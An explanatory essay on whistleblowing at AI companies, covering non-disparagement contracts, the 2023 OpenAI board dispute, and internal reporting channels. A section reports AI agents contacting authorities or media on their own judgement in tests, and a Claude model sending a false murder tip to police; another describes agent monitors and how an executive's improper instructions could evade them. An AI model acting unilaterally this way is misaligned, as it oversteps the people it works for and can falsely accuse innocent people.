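Until recently, a secret project at an AI company needed a good deal of human labour, but that is changing quickly. According to KSL's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work building its next AI models*, a Reuters report, Anthropic's model Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from 1% in March. It at least collaborated on more than 90%, and none of the measured work was fully autonomous. IT之家, a Chinese technology site, explains in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) that "leading" means Claude does most of a task from a high-level instruction while people supervise. Claude also did the grading for this measure, which is a reason to treat the exact percentage with some caution.

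Other companies publish different measures. By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 days of AI agents' work for every day of human work, whereas before June it used less agent work than human work. Google put the AI-generated share of its new code at 75% in April, with engineers approving the code, according to EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code*. Fortune (2026) reported in June that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code added to Anthropic's codebase.

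These figures don't measure how many human witnesses have disappeared, since a person who approves AI-written code may still read it closely. OpenAI reports that people set its research priorities and decide whether to release a system, and that people intervened at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a human four to eight hours. In 2026, then, several people would probably still have a chance to notice a plot to train and release a disloyal model, and the speed of automation is more worrying than its current level.

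Several OpenAI teams have held office hours to help colleagues whose experiments had gone wrong. Attendance has fallen this year, and one team has stopped holding them, because researchers now ask AI agents instead. This is more efficient, as OpenAI says, but it is easy to overlook that there are now fewer conversations in which a colleague might learn that somebody is running an odd experiment.

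Traditionally, a second engineer reads each code change before it takes effect. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that an automated Claude reviewer now checks every proposed change at Anthropic. In a retrospective test, this reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on the company's website. The automated check can add to human review, but if it replaced human review, a second engineer would no longer see each change and be able to report a suspicious one.

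Automation does create a new kind of evidence. A chief executive can give an employee an improper instruction in a corridor and leave no record, but an instruction to an AI agent is text that a company can store. It is hard to find people to read that text. Anthropic had about 30,000 agents running on its main internal platform at any one time in August. Its monitoring software checks every action before the agent takes it and blocks about one in 47,000. Other monitors examine finished work and flag roughly 100,000 transcripts a week, of which about 50, or one in 2,000, reach a human reviewer.

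These monitors look mainly for agents that exceed their instructions. An agent that follows an executive's improper instruction may not trigger them, and the executive may have authority over the people who decide what the monitors look for. Stored instructions would protect against a power grab only if someone the executive cannot fire could search them, and the executive could not delete them or turn off the logging.

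### The removal of OpenAI's chief executive in 2023

In November 2023 OpenAI's board removed the company's chief executive, Sam Altman. He returned five days later after employees protested. This is the closest documented case of insiders at an AI company taking concerns about its leader to a board. The dispute was over Altman's candour and was not a proven power grab. Altman denies that he deceived anyone.

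Much of the detail comes from May 2026 testimony in a lawsuit against OpenAI by Elon Musk, a co-founder who now runs a competitor. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist and a board member at the time of the removal, had been thinking about his concerns for about a year beforehand, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. RTÉ reported that he testified to spending about a year gathering evidence to show directors a "consistent pattern of lying".

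Helen Toner, another director, said the decision began when Sutskever confided in her. Newsday quotes her saying that the directors spoke of "a pattern of behavior" and that there was "no one single cause". Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, had seen something similar. In Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026), she describes her concern that Altman told one person one thing and another person the opposite. Only someone who talks to both people can notice that, and in most companies that is a senior executive.

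Toner testified at the trial that she learned about ChatGPT from screenshots on Twitter, and that this did not surprise her because she was used to the board not being well informed (Robertson and Lopatto, 2026). A board that poorly informed depends on an insider coming forward.

Altman gave the court a different account. He called himself "an honest and trustworthy business person", according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates* (2026), said there had been "misunderstandings" and denied trying to deceive the board. He also criticised how the directors had handled his removal. OpenAI argued that Musk's lawsuit was mainly an attempt to undermine a competitor. The witnesses against Altman also had interests of their own. Toner lost her board seat when he returned. Tasha McCauley, a director since 2018, resigned after his reinstatement, according to The Mendocino Voice (2026).

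The case is evidence against a simple version of the claim that employees notice first. The company's leaders raised the concerns, while the staff who protested wanted the chief executive back. The staff may have thought the board was wrong, or not known what the directors knew. Their shares may also have influenced them, though Sutskever helped to remove the chief executive despite his own stake in OpenAI. He valued that stake at about $7 billion when he testified, ABC7 News reported.

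The case also shows that a reporting system designed for single, clear events handles a long pattern of small deceptions poorly. Sutskever needed about a year, a board seat and the confidence of other directors. A junior researcher with the same suspicions would have had neither the seat nor that confidence, and probably much weaker evidence. Even with a majority of the board convinced, Altman's removal lasted less than a week.

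### Reports from AI systems

If AI agents take over work that people used to witness, the agents will also see the evidence. An agent that an executive tells to hide a training run has evidence of the run even if no employee does. Researchers have begun to test what agents do in such situations, and *AI Snitches Get Glitches* (2026) summarises two of these tests. SnitchBench gives agents an email tool and evidence of serious harm, then counts how often they contact government authorities or the media. WhistleBench also counts writing to files without permission as reporting, and varies the difficulty of the task, the moral framing, the instructions and the tools.

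Both tests show that agents can report wrongdoing unprompted, but not that their reports would be reliable. An invented scenario usually makes the wrongdoing obvious, whereas a real power grab would look like a customer project or a reorganisation. An agent sees only the files its task requires and may have no way to learn that the board approved the project. Someone could also plant false documents so that an agent accuses an innocent colleague.

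A Claude model has already sent a false murder tip to the Philadelphia police. Anthropic's agents made more than a billion decisions in August. If agents wrongly reported someone once in every million decisions, they would make over 1,000 false accusations a month, and an agency that received them would soon stop reading them. Companies also have good reason to object to any agent that can send their confidential files to a journalist on its own judgement.

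A more cautious design would have the agent refuse the task and alert a named group inside the company, which could check the facts before anyone made an accusation. Refusal alone would restore part of the protection that reluctant soldiers and officials once provided. But the design fails if the group answers to the executive whose conduct is in question, and it fails completely if the agent is secretly loyal to that executive.

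## Removing contract terms that silence employees

An employee who sees evidence of a hidden safety failure or an insider power grab may already have promised not to talk about it. OpenAI asked departing employees for that promise and threatened to take away their vested equity if they refused. Google DeepMind put it in employment contracts, so some researchers had agreed, before they knew of any problems, never to criticise the company. Both companies have since relaxed these terms, OpenAI more than Google.

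### OpenAI's exit agreements

In mid-May 2024 the two leaders of OpenAI's superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI far more capable than people, resigned within hours of each other. Other safety researchers had left in the months before, and most had said little about why. On 17 May the news site Vox published *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can't* (Piper, 2024), which offered an explanation for their silence. OpenAI's exit agreement barred former employees from criticising the company for the rest of their lives and from acknowledging that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign it, or signed and later broke it, could lose all their vested equity, which Piper thought was likely to be worth millions of dollars.

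The ban on mentioning the agreement helps explain why the public heard nothing about it for years. People who had signed could not describe the terms without breaking them, so it was easier to learn about them from someone who had refused. Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on AI governance at OpenAI, had resigned in April because he had lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly as it approached human-level AI. He declined to sign, although his equity was worth nearly $2 million and made up about 85% of his family's net worth. He then said publicly that he had given up the equity. He still had an employee's ordinary duty of confidentiality, so he could criticise OpenAI but not publish its secrets.

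Altman apologised the next day in a post reprinted in *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*. He wrote that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and would not do so if people declined to sign. He said that the provision should never have been in any document and that he had not known about it. He called it one of the few times he had been "genuinely embarrassed" running the company.

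Piper's second report, on 22 May, made that account harder to accept. It drew on hundreds of leaked documents, according to Gizmodo, and Altman's signature was on some that gave the company power over former employees' equity. According to a passage of the report quoted by the blogger Hasnain, Jason Kwon, then the chief strategy officer, told staff that the provision dated from 2019, that his team had noticed it about a month earlier, and that the delay was his fault. But Kwon had signed a separation letter under which people with vested units were "required to sign a release of claims agreement within 60 days" to keep them.

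Chief executives sign many corporate papers, so a signature does not prove that an executive read the document or understood how lawyers would use it. It is harder to believe that nobody senior noticed a condition that the company put to departing staff in plain language for five years, and Kwon conceded in his message that his team knew about it before the press did.

On 23 May OpenAI began writing to former employees to say that it had not cancelled and would not cancel any vested units, whether or not they had signed. It also released them from the non-disparagement clause unless the clause bound both sides. Kokotajlo's equity was therefore safe, though he could not have known that when he refused to sign.

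Outsiders had trouble checking how many people the release reached. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, an essay from that period, says that hundreds of former employees had been unable to criticise the company and that few had publicly confirmed their release. It borrows an idea from internet companies that feared secret government demands for customer data. Such a company would state on its website that it had never received a demand, and delete the statement if one arrived. Readers could then infer what had happened without the company breaking any law. Former OpenAI employees could likewise state publicly that no non-disparagement agreement restricted them, and readers could infer that those who didn't might still be bound.

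### How the pressure worked

The pressure to sign came from the order in which OpenAI presented its documents. Most people who signed were presumably not bribed or threatened in any way they would have recognised when they joined.

1. A new employee accepts a pay package that consists largely of equity. One line in the paperwork says that anyone who leaves must sign a general release, meaning a promise not to sue over past events. Releases are common, and nothing about this one suggests a ban on criticism.
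2. The equity vests over several years. The employee regards it as earned, like salary already in the bank, and may take out a mortgage on that assumption.
3. The employee resigns and receives the exit papers. Only now does it become clear that the release comes with a lifelong non-disparagement clause.
4. The time to decide is short. In two cases that Vox reviewed, the papers expired after seven days, and former employees who asked for longer to consult a lawyer met resistance.
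5. Signing does not end the company's hold. OpenAI was private, so its staff could not sell on a stock exchange and had to wait for sales that the company organised. The leaked documents let OpenAI exclude people from those sales, which could make their equity worthless in practice without anyone cancelling it.
6. The former employee cannot tell colleagues about any of this, so the next person to resign starts again at the first step, equally unprepared.

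In an ordinary severance agreement, the company offers something extra, such as three months' pay, and the employee can turn it down and be no worse off. OpenAI instead offered departing employees equity they already had. Some lawyers doubted that these agreements were valid, because contract law generally requires each side to give something new in exchange for the other's promise, and it disfavors unexpected terms. OpenAI could have replied that the equity had always been conditional on a signed release. The company withdrew the terms before anyone tested the question in court.

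### The complaint to the Securities and Exchange Commission

In July 2024 the Washington Post reported that whistleblowers had complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) about OpenAI's agreements. The office of Senator Charles Grassley, who later introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, had given the newspaper a copy of the whistleblowers' letter. The complaint relied on SEC Rule 21F-17, adopted in 2011, which forbids impeding anyone from contacting the agency's staff about a possible securities violation, including by enforcing or threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement.

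The letter alleged four faults in OpenAI's employment, severance and confidentiality agreements:

- The non-disparagement clauses made no exception for reports to the SEC.
- Employees needed the company's consent before they gave confidential information to federal authorities.
- The agreements were themselves confidential, so an employee could not show a regulator the offending terms without breaking them.
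- Employees had to give up any reward that the government might pay them for a report.

The whistleblowers asked the SEC to fine OpenAI for each improper agreement and to make the company tell staff about their right to report. OpenAI answered that its whistleblower policy protected employees' right to make protected disclosures, and that it had already removed non-disparagement terms from its departure process. No SEC penalty or settlement over the agreements is publicly known. The SEC often keeps investigations confidential and closes many without announcing it, so the lack of a public penalty does not show that the agreements were lawful.

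Earlier cases suggest that the complaint was serious. In 2015 the SEC fined the engineering company KBR $130,000 for making witnesses in internal investigations sign a statement that they could be disciplined for discussing the matter without the legal department's approval. The wording was enough for a fine, even though the agency knew of nobody whom the statement had actually stopped. In 2023 the SEC fined Monolith Resources, a privately held energy company, for separation agreements in which employees gave up whistleblower rewards. Being private would therefore not have exempted OpenAI from the rule.

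The case closest to OpenAI's is that of D. E. Shaw, an investment firm that paid the SEC $10 million in 2023. To receive deferred pay, departing employees had to declare that they had filed no complaints with the government. The firm had issued a policy in 2017 telling staff that they could talk to regulators, but the SEC did not consider this enough because the firm took years to change the contracts.

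However, the rule protects only communication with one agency about one kind of wrongdoing, so, like Sarbanes-Oxley, it leaves a gap when a company has told investors nothing false. It also does not help an employee who wants to go to a safety regulator instead. The fines are small compared with the value of a leading AI company. The rule probably works best by giving company lawyers a reason to add an exception for government reports to every contract, since doing so takes almost no effort.

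### Anthropic's severance terms

Soon after the OpenAI affair, a critic alleged online that Anthropic had also offered at least one employee money to promise never to criticise the company and to keep that promise secret. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, replied on the forum LessWrong in July 2024. He said that Anthropic had never tied non-disparagement to vested equity, but had included non-disparagement clauses by default in severance agreements and in some employment contracts outside the United States. He said the company had decided that these clauses conflicted with its mission and had been removing them since 1 June.

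McCandlish added that anyone who had signed was free to say so, and that Anthropic would not enforce the clauses against people who wanted to raise safety concerns. He regretted that some agreements had been unclear about whether employees could mention that the agreements existed. A former employee replied that his had been clear, since it explicitly forbade him to discuss its existence. He also said that Anthropic had now released him from it.

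Anthropic's practice was milder than OpenAI's because employees who refused lost only the severance offer. The effect on the public was much the same, because people who knew each company well had agreed to stay silent, and outsiders could not tell whether they were keeping an agreement or had no complaints. In October 2024 Anthropic committed in its Responsible Scaling Policy, the document that sets out its safety procedures, that any future non-disparagement clause would leave people free to raise safety concerns and to disclose that the clause existed.

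The word "safety" could cause disputes here. A report that a model can help make a weapon is plainly a safety concern. But if a former manager says that a founder is misleading the board and gathering control of the company's models, the manager might mean this as a safety concern, and the company's lawyers might call it a personal attack.

Non-disparagement clauses probably do more to suppress reports of power grabs than reports of safety failures. Evidence of a safety failure is usually technical, such as logs and test results, and a confidentiality clause already covers it. The evidence against Altman in 2023 consisted largely of colleagues' judgements about his honesty. A non-disparagement clause forbids such statements, and an exception limited to safety might not allow them.

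### The protest at Google DeepMind

Sofia Liguori, a research engineer at Google DeepMind in London, resigned on 20 October 2026 over the company's military contracts and then criticised it in public. Her contract banned her from publicly criticising the company for life. She told Breese (2026), in *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza*, that she had always been prepared to lose her job over her activism, but "being sued by Google is different". Her colleagues checked their own contracts and found similar clauses.

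The Washington Post examined one of the contracts and interviewed two employees for a report on 3 November. According to Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind* (2026), which summarises the report, dozens of staff joined an internal discussion of the clauses, and some compared them to George Orwell's *1984*. The researchers worried most that people would censor themselves about risks the public ought to know about. One told the Post that the public "deserves to know" and often learns of harms only when staff speak out (quoted in Wilkins, *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth*, 2026).

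A Google executive told UK staff that the company does not enforce the clause against people who have left. A spokesperson said that Google had recently removed the part of its standard contract that extended the ban beyond employment. The company also pointed to its internal channels for safety concerns and said it had always encouraged open dialogue. Liguori's experience gives staff some reason to doubt this last response. She told Breese that a senior manager had refused her request to discuss an Israeli government contract at a team meeting, and that links she posted internally were deleted for breaking a rule against aggressive language if they contained the word "genocide".

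The first two answers left the existing contracts unchanged, and the staff want those changed too. They may succeed, as *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (Steinhorn, 2026) reported on 1 December that the company was looking to amend the old contracts retroactively. The article is sympathetic to DeepMind's union organisers and does not quote Google on this point, so it is best read as a sign of where talks are heading. About 1,200 employees in London are due to vote on whether to form a union, which would let them bargain over such terms collectively. The organisers say DeepMind's position is that a union could negotiate over hours and holiday pay but not over which projects people work on.

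Google can reasonably defend part of the restriction. An employer can expect its employees not to campaign against it in public while they have access to its plans, and customers might be reluctant to share information with a company whose engineers denounce them. These reasons largely disappear once someone leaves. Confidentiality still protects the plans, and defamation law still protects the company from damaging falsehoods. The lifelong clause also bans opinions and criticism based on public facts.

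Liguori objects to contracts that the press had already reported and that no one has shown to be unlawful. In Ette Media's *'Public still unaware of Google’s complicity'* (2026), she says that companies are handing over AI without safeguards and giving up their ability to monitor its use. She thinks AI that works as designed can be more dangerous than AI that escapes control. Even if she is right, this is an argument about policy and may not reveal any wrongdoing. British law voids contract terms that would prevent a protected disclosure, but as Radar Digital points out, it does not protect every public criticism. A former employee with Liguori's views therefore depends on the company giving up the clause.

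### Why an unenforceable clause still deters

A DeepMind employee quoted in The A.V. Club's *NDA-bound Google researchers want freedom to publicly discuss AI risks* reasoned that if the clause cannot be enforced, "the reason is to basically intimidate people". That intention is hard to prove, since lawyers copy standard terms from one contract to the next without much thought. But the clause can intimidate employees whether or not the company intended it to.

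Suppose a former employee is considering an article about a former employer. Let q be the chance that the company starts a legal dispute, C the cost of fighting it, p the chance that the employee then loses, and E the equity at stake. The expected cost of publishing is

q × (C + p × E).

Suppose there is a 20% chance that the company sues (q), the defence would cost the employee $150,000 (C), and there is a 10% chance that the court enforces the clause (p), in which case the employee loses another $2 million (E). The expected cost to the employee is then 0.2 × ($150,000 + 0.1 × $2 million), or $70,000. If a lawyer is certain that the clause would fail in court, p is zero, but the expected cost falls only to $30,000 because the employee would still have to pay for the defence. These figures are invented, but with any realistic ones the employee would still face an expected cost when p is zero.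 The benefit of the article, meanwhile, goes almost entirely to the public.

An average also understates the fear, because someone with most of their savings in one company's shares will worry more about the small chance of losing them all than about the $70,000. In American courts each side normally pays its own lawyers, so even a winner can end up poorer. In England the loser usually pays most of the winner's costs, which helps a former employee with a strong case but frightens one with a doubtful case. Google's parent company could easily afford to carry on a lawsuit for years.

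A clause can silence employees even if the company never enforces it. OpenAI stressed that it had never taken back vested equity, which is to its credit but may also mean that nobody gave it cause to. Liguori distinguishes between "our perception of the boundaries and the real boundaries", and urges colleagues to test them. She has a point, and her resignation did influence Google. But testing the boundaries is a lot to ask of someone with a mortgage, especially when the company could clarify them in a letter.

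A promise not to enforce, like the one from Google's executive, lowers q only to the extent that people trust it. A new executive could change course, and the promise might not cover a critic who does serious damage. A dependable release would be in writing, addressed to each person who signed, and irrevocable. It would cancel any ban on mentioning the agreement and state that criticism can't affect the person's equity or their chance to sell it. Publishing the text would let journalists and future employees check it. In June 2024, current and former staff of several AI companies asked for much of this in an open letter on the "right to warn".

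### Reading an employment or exit contract

A term that silences an employee may be outside the non-disclosure agreement, as at OpenAI, where the important powers were in the equity documents. An employee should collect the offer letter, the confidentiality agreement, the equity plan, the arbitration agreement and any policies they mention, and check which one prevails if they conflict. This is much easier before accepting a job than in the week after resigning. Anyone who receives exit papers with a short deadline can ask in writing for more time and for confirmation of what happens to their vested equity if they don't sign. The reply may be useful evidence later.

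| Term | Legitimate purpose | Warning signs |
|---|---|---|
| Confidentiality | Protects model weights, unpublished research, security flaws and customers' data | Covers every non-public fact about the company, or the agreement itself |
| Non-disparagement | Can help two sides end a dispute if both make the promise | Binds only the employee, lasts for life, or covers true statements and opinions |
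| Equity forfeiture | Ends vesting when someone leaves; may recover shares after proven theft or fraud | Takes vested equity for criticism or for refusing to sign a release |
| Buy-back rights | Let a private company control who owns its shares | Allow purchase below market value, or let the company exclude critics from share sales |
| Arbitration | Can be faster and cheaper than court, and keeps trade secrets out of public records | Keeps the outcome secret and makes no exception for retaliation claims |
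| Duty to notify the employer | Gives the company time to protect trade secrets when a court orders someone to testify | Applies to voluntary reports to government, which reveals the whistleblower |
| Carve-outs for reports to government | Tell employees what they may still do | Name only one agency, require approval first, or cover only breaches of law |

Confidentiality is the best-justified restriction, and employees should expect to accept a strict version of it. Buy-back rights and arbitration are also ordinary terms, and they should be judged by how much discretion they leave to the company. Sarbanes-Oxley already prevents employers from forcing retaliation claims under that act into arbitration, and a bill before Congress would extend such a ban to AI whistleblowers. A one-sided, lifelong non-disparagement clause is hard to justify, and keeping it secret is even harder to justify.

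The carve-out deserves the closest reading because it can override everything above it. A good carve-out states that nothing in any agreement with the company prevents the employee from telling any government body about a suspected violation or a serious danger, or from accepting a reward for doing so. It also states that the employee doesn't need to notify the company or get its permission. The words "serious danger" matter because they cover conduct that breaks no law. A contract should also include a notice of the federal trade-secret immunity. An employer that omits this notice cannot recover some kinds of damages if it later sues the employee over trade secrets.

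When an employee suspects an insider power grab, it also matters who exercises each power in the contract. Equity plans often let the board, or someone it appoints, decide on forfeiture and share sales "in its sole discretion". A chief executive with this power could take away the shares of an employee who accuses them, or stop the employee from selling. A safer plan would give the decision to independent directors whenever the employee has made a report. The government carve-out has a similar weakness, because an executive who wants control of a government may already have allies in the agency that receives the report. The carve-out should therefore allow reports to more than one branch of government, including members of Congress and state attorneys general.

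## Setting up reporting channels inside the company

Most employees who report a concern try their own company first. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit that supports whistleblowers at AI companies, cites SEC figures on this in *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025). About 75% of successful SEC whistleblowers had first raised the matter internally, as had 95% of those in the retaliation cases the agency documented. The second figure is higher partly because an employer can punish only people it knows about. Still, the gap means that a company has to give staff good reasons to use its internal channel.

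### The "right to warn" letter

On 4 June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven of them, including Daniel Kokotajlo, were from OpenAI, and the four who still worked there signed anonymously. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind was the only current employee of either company to sign by name. Three prominent computer scientists, Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, endorsed the letter.

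The signatories argued that AI companies know much more than outsiders about the risks of their systems, have only weak duties to tell governments and none to tell the public, and have financial reasons to avoid oversight. Until governments can supervise the companies effectively, employees are among the few people who can hold them to account. But confidentiality agreements allowed them to raise concerns only with the companies themselves, and ordinary whistleblower laws focus on illegal conduct. They asked companies to do four things:

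1. Neither make nor enforce agreements that forbid criticism about risks, and never punish such criticism through vested equity.
2. Set up a verifiably anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert organisation.
3. Support a culture of open criticism, in public as well as internally, as long as trade secrets stay protected.
4. Not retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

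OpenAI and Anthropic have largely met the first request by giving up most non-disparagement clauses. The second has had a partial response. OpenAI opened an anonymous Integrity Line in April 2024, before the letter appeared. The week before the letter, it also announced a Safety and Security Committee that included many of its directors, according to VentureBeat's *More OpenAI researchers slam company on safety*. It published its reporting policy that October. But reports to the Integrity Line go to the company's own Compliance team, and the signatories wanted a line that also reached the board, regulators and outside experts.

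Companies' strongest objection is to the fourth request, which would let employees publish confidential material on their own judgement. Nobody can take back a dangerous technical detail once it is online. OpenAI (2026) says that it still distinguishes between raising concerns and revealing trade secrets. It cites national security in forbidding employees to reveal trade secrets, except where the law protects the disclosure.

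The signatories partly anticipated this. They accepted that nobody should release confidential information unnecessarily, and that employees should first use an adequate anonymous process once one exists. But they did not say who decides whether a process is adequate or has failed, and an employee who has just lost an argument with management is likely to think it has failed. A narrower promise might protect someone who reveals that the company released a model that had failed a safety test, but not someone who publishes the prompts that made it fail. Companies that dislike the fourth request have a good reason to build a channel that works, since the signatories agreed to try one before going public.

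### What the companies have published

Two advocacy groups compare the companies' whistleblowing policies. AIWI has campaigned since July 2025 for companies to publish them. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, grades them in its *AI Safety Index*. Russell, who endorsed the letter, sits on the panel that awards the index's overall grades. The July edition, *AI Safety Index* (2026), rates each policy from 0 to 10 on 29 points, using published documents and the companies' answers to a survey. The table also draws on an earlier round of answers, the institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (2025).

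| Company | What outsiders can read | Who receives reports | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A policy on breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy; its general whistleblowing policy is internal | The Responsible Scaling Officer, through an outside platform that allows anonymity | 5.7 |
| Google DeepMind | Google's code of conduct; the detailed policies are internal | By its own account, directors, compliance, legal and HR staff, and an outside party | 5.6 |
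| OpenAI | A full policy, revised in January 2026 | Managers, Compliance, HR, Legal and security staff, or the anonymous Integrity Line | 5.4 |
| Meta | Its code of conduct and harassment policy; its whistleblower policy is internal | Under a planned AI protocol, a governance team, the Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk | 4.7 |
| xAI | A general statement that staff may warn government agencies | By its own account, legal and HR staff or a manager | 1.0 |

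The index does not grade Microsoft, but names it among large companies that publish annual whistleblowing statistics.

The scores are too rough to rank the top three companies. OpenAI gets 0 for anonymous two-way communication, although its *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) describes it. OpenAI also gets 10 for a separate channel for complaints about senior executives, but AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) found no such channel in the policy. Google gets 0 for acknowledging reports within seven days, although Google DeepMind told the institute in 2025 that its policy includes this commitment. Outsiders cannot check because Google has not published the policy. The institute also gives 0 wherever it has no information, so xAI's score may partly reflect secrecy.

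Even an accurate policy score would not measure how a company treats its critics. The Future of Life Institute notes that Meta won an emergency arbitration ruling barring a former director, Sarah Wynn-Williams, from promoting her memoir about the company. She faces a fine of $50,000 for each breach. The dispute is not about AI safety, but Meta's employees will probably give it more weight than the code of conduct. A company's policy may also be unenforceable. AIWI warns that the at-will terms in most American technology contracts usually leave management free to act as it likes.

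### Whether staff know and trust the channels

No published survey gives the share of employees at leading AI companies who know about these channels or trust them. AIWI interviewed current and former insiders and concluded that many did not know or understand their company's system. In AIWI's *AI Companies*, one insider expected using official channels to bring "subtle, indirect consequences rather than overt retaliation". Another said managers automatically learned who had attended training on whistleblowing. AIWI gives no sample size, and people willing to talk to a whistleblower group may be unusually distrustful. AIWI and Coventry University are now running an anonymous survey of staff at six companies, but AIWI has not yet published results.

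The closest academic work, the University of Manchester's *AI engineers know the ethical risks presented by AI* (2026), covers a wider group. It reports on interviews with engineers in technology, finance, chip manufacturing and research. The engineers could easily identify ethical risks, but many lacked the authority, incentives or support to act.

Each company could fill this gap with an anonymous staff survey. The index suggests a benchmark of at least 70% of staff agreeing that they can raise safety concerns without fear. A company should also check the figure for each large team, because 70% overall could hide a safety team in which hardly anyone agrees.

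### Who may report, and how anonymously

A channel should be open to everyone likely to see evidence of wrongdoing, which at an AI company includes contractors, outside testers and former employees. OpenAI's policy covers interns and anyone who provides services to the company, but it mentions former employees only in its appendix for the European Union. It also tells outside workers to take misconduct concerns to their own employer first, unless OpenAI employees are involved or there is an emergency. A contractor who notices strange training data might therefore report it to a staffing agency that cannot assess it and does not want to lose the client. If nearly all reports come from permanent staff, a company should suspect that it is turning others away or that they don't know they can use the channel.

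Anonymous reporting usually works through an outside platform. The employee writes from a personal device, receives a random password and logs in later to answer questions. OpenAI says it cannot see the metadata that would identify the sender. But if only three people saw a test result, managers can guess who reported it even without metadata. The person who receives the report can make guessing harder by requesting records from a whole team instead of only the few files mentioned in the report.

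When managers ask who made a report, that is an obvious sign of failure. A rising share of anonymous reports is harder to interpret. It may mean that employees have become afraid to give their names, or that people who used to stay silent have started to trust the platform. If the total number of reports is rising too, the second explanation is more likely.

### Who investigates

Company lawyers are an awkward choice to investigate reports because they have to act in the company's interest. They may also be able to keep their discussions of a report out of a later court case by claiming legal privilege. AIWI criticised OpenAI's earlier policy for relying on the company's legal team. The 2026 version gives Compliance the central role, though AIWI still finds it unclear how independent Compliance is from lawyers and executives.

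Anthropic's policy, as AIWI described it in December 2025, sent reports to the Responsible Scaling Officer, who was then Jared Kaplan, one of the company's founders. The officer understands the subject well but has to judge complaints about safety rules they are responsible for applying. Google DeepMind says its investigators include AI experts and can hire outside ones without management's approval. Google DeepMind's arrangement is the best designed, if its unpublished policy matches this description.

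How a company classifies a report can matter as much as who reads it. OpenAI investigates misconduct, such as fraud or an intentional breach of its safety policies, by gathering documents and interviewing people. For an "AI Safety Concern", Compliance instead consults experts to find out whether the right people are making the decision with enough information, and may pass the matter to senior leaders or the board's safety committee. Under the company's policy, this is not a formal investigation.

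Suppose the engineer whose model copied passwords reports it under such a policy. Compliance might find that the manager who approved the release had the authority to do so and had seen the test results, and close the case without deciding whether the model is safe. OpenAI has a reasonable defence, since experts often disagree in good faith about safety and a compliance officer should not overrule them. But somebody should investigate whether the manager marked the finding as resolved when it was not, because that is a question of fact. A company that closes most safety reports as business decisions without anyone opening the logs is probably leaving such questions uninvestigated.

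Reports also have to bypass any executive they accuse. Anthropic's policy sends complaints about the Responsible Scaling Officer to the company's president instead. Meta says all reports under its planned protocol will ultimately reach the Chief AI Officer, and it mentions no exception for reports about that officer. Under a policy like this, an accused executive might learn of a report before the investigation starts, even if everyone follows the rules.

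### Deadlines and feedback

OpenAI aims to acknowledge a misconduct report within two business days and to give an update within 30. For safety concerns, it sets no deadline and promises only to say when the review has ended. Even an update within 30 days would come too late for an engineer whose model is due for release in ten. A channel for AI safety needs an urgent track, on which a named person can delay a release for a few days while someone checks the facts. A mistaken or malicious report could then hold up a product, so a director should have to approve any longer delay. The deadlines are too long if reviews routinely finish after the model is in use.

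Employees who hear nothing will assume that the company has buried their report, and may go to a regulator or journalist. Monthly updates, which California's SB 53 requires for some reports, would reduce this risk. AIWI found no commitment to such updates in OpenAI's policy, and no right of appeal. Only Google scores any points for appeals in the index. If outsiders hear about matters that the company has already closed, its reviews or explanations are probably inadequate.

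The company should also keep in touch with the employee after it closes the case. OpenAI says that in some types of case it may contact the employee after 30 to 45 days to ask about retaliation. The institute recommends monitoring for at least 12 months, which makes more sense because a manager can easily wait until the next performance review or equity award to retaliate.

### What the board and the public see

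Directors need regular figures on reports and the full details of serious cases. Under OpenAI's policy, staff may notify the board's audit or safety committee, depending on the matter, but they don't have to, so employees decide what the people above their own supervisors find out. If a director first learns of a serious problem from the press, as Helen Toner learned of ChatGPT from Twitter, the arrangement is probably not working.

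All nine companies in the index score 0 for measuring how well their reporting systems work. By contrast, AIWI cites a 2024 study of 70 Dutch companies in which 54% published statistics on whistleblowing. AIWI wants AI companies to publish how many reports they receive and resolve, how many are anonymous, how many employees complain of retaliation and what share of whistleblowers leave afterwards. Anthropic has committed to monitoring compliance with its policy, including through external reviews, and AIWI is urging it to publish the results. A company with few reports may need to publish ranges instead of exact numbers so that nobody can identify the people involved.

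### Why more reports can be a good sign

Companies may hesitate to publish these figures because a high number looks bad. In a 2018 article for NAVEX Global, which sells reporting systems, accounting researchers Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch note that many executive teams aim for zero reports. But a company can easily receive no reports if its employees don't know the system exists.

Stubben and Welch (2020), in *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems*, tested whether a low number of internal reports is a good sign. They analysed nearly two million reports from more than 1,000 listed American companies, drawn from some 15 years of anonymised NAVEX data. They counted a system as more actively used if, among other things, employees filed more reports and gave more information in them. Companies with more active systems had fewer and smaller government fines and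 major lawsuits. According to an interview with Welch in JD Supra's *Advantages of a Whistleblower Hotline*, these companies were also more profitable, and regulators received fewer outside reports about them.

The number of reports a company receives depends on how many problems it has and what share of them employees report. Suppose one company has 100 problems and its staff report 40% of them, while another has 200 and its staff report 5%. The first receives 40 reports and the second only 10, despite having twice as many problems. The first can also fix more problems before they turn into lawsuits.

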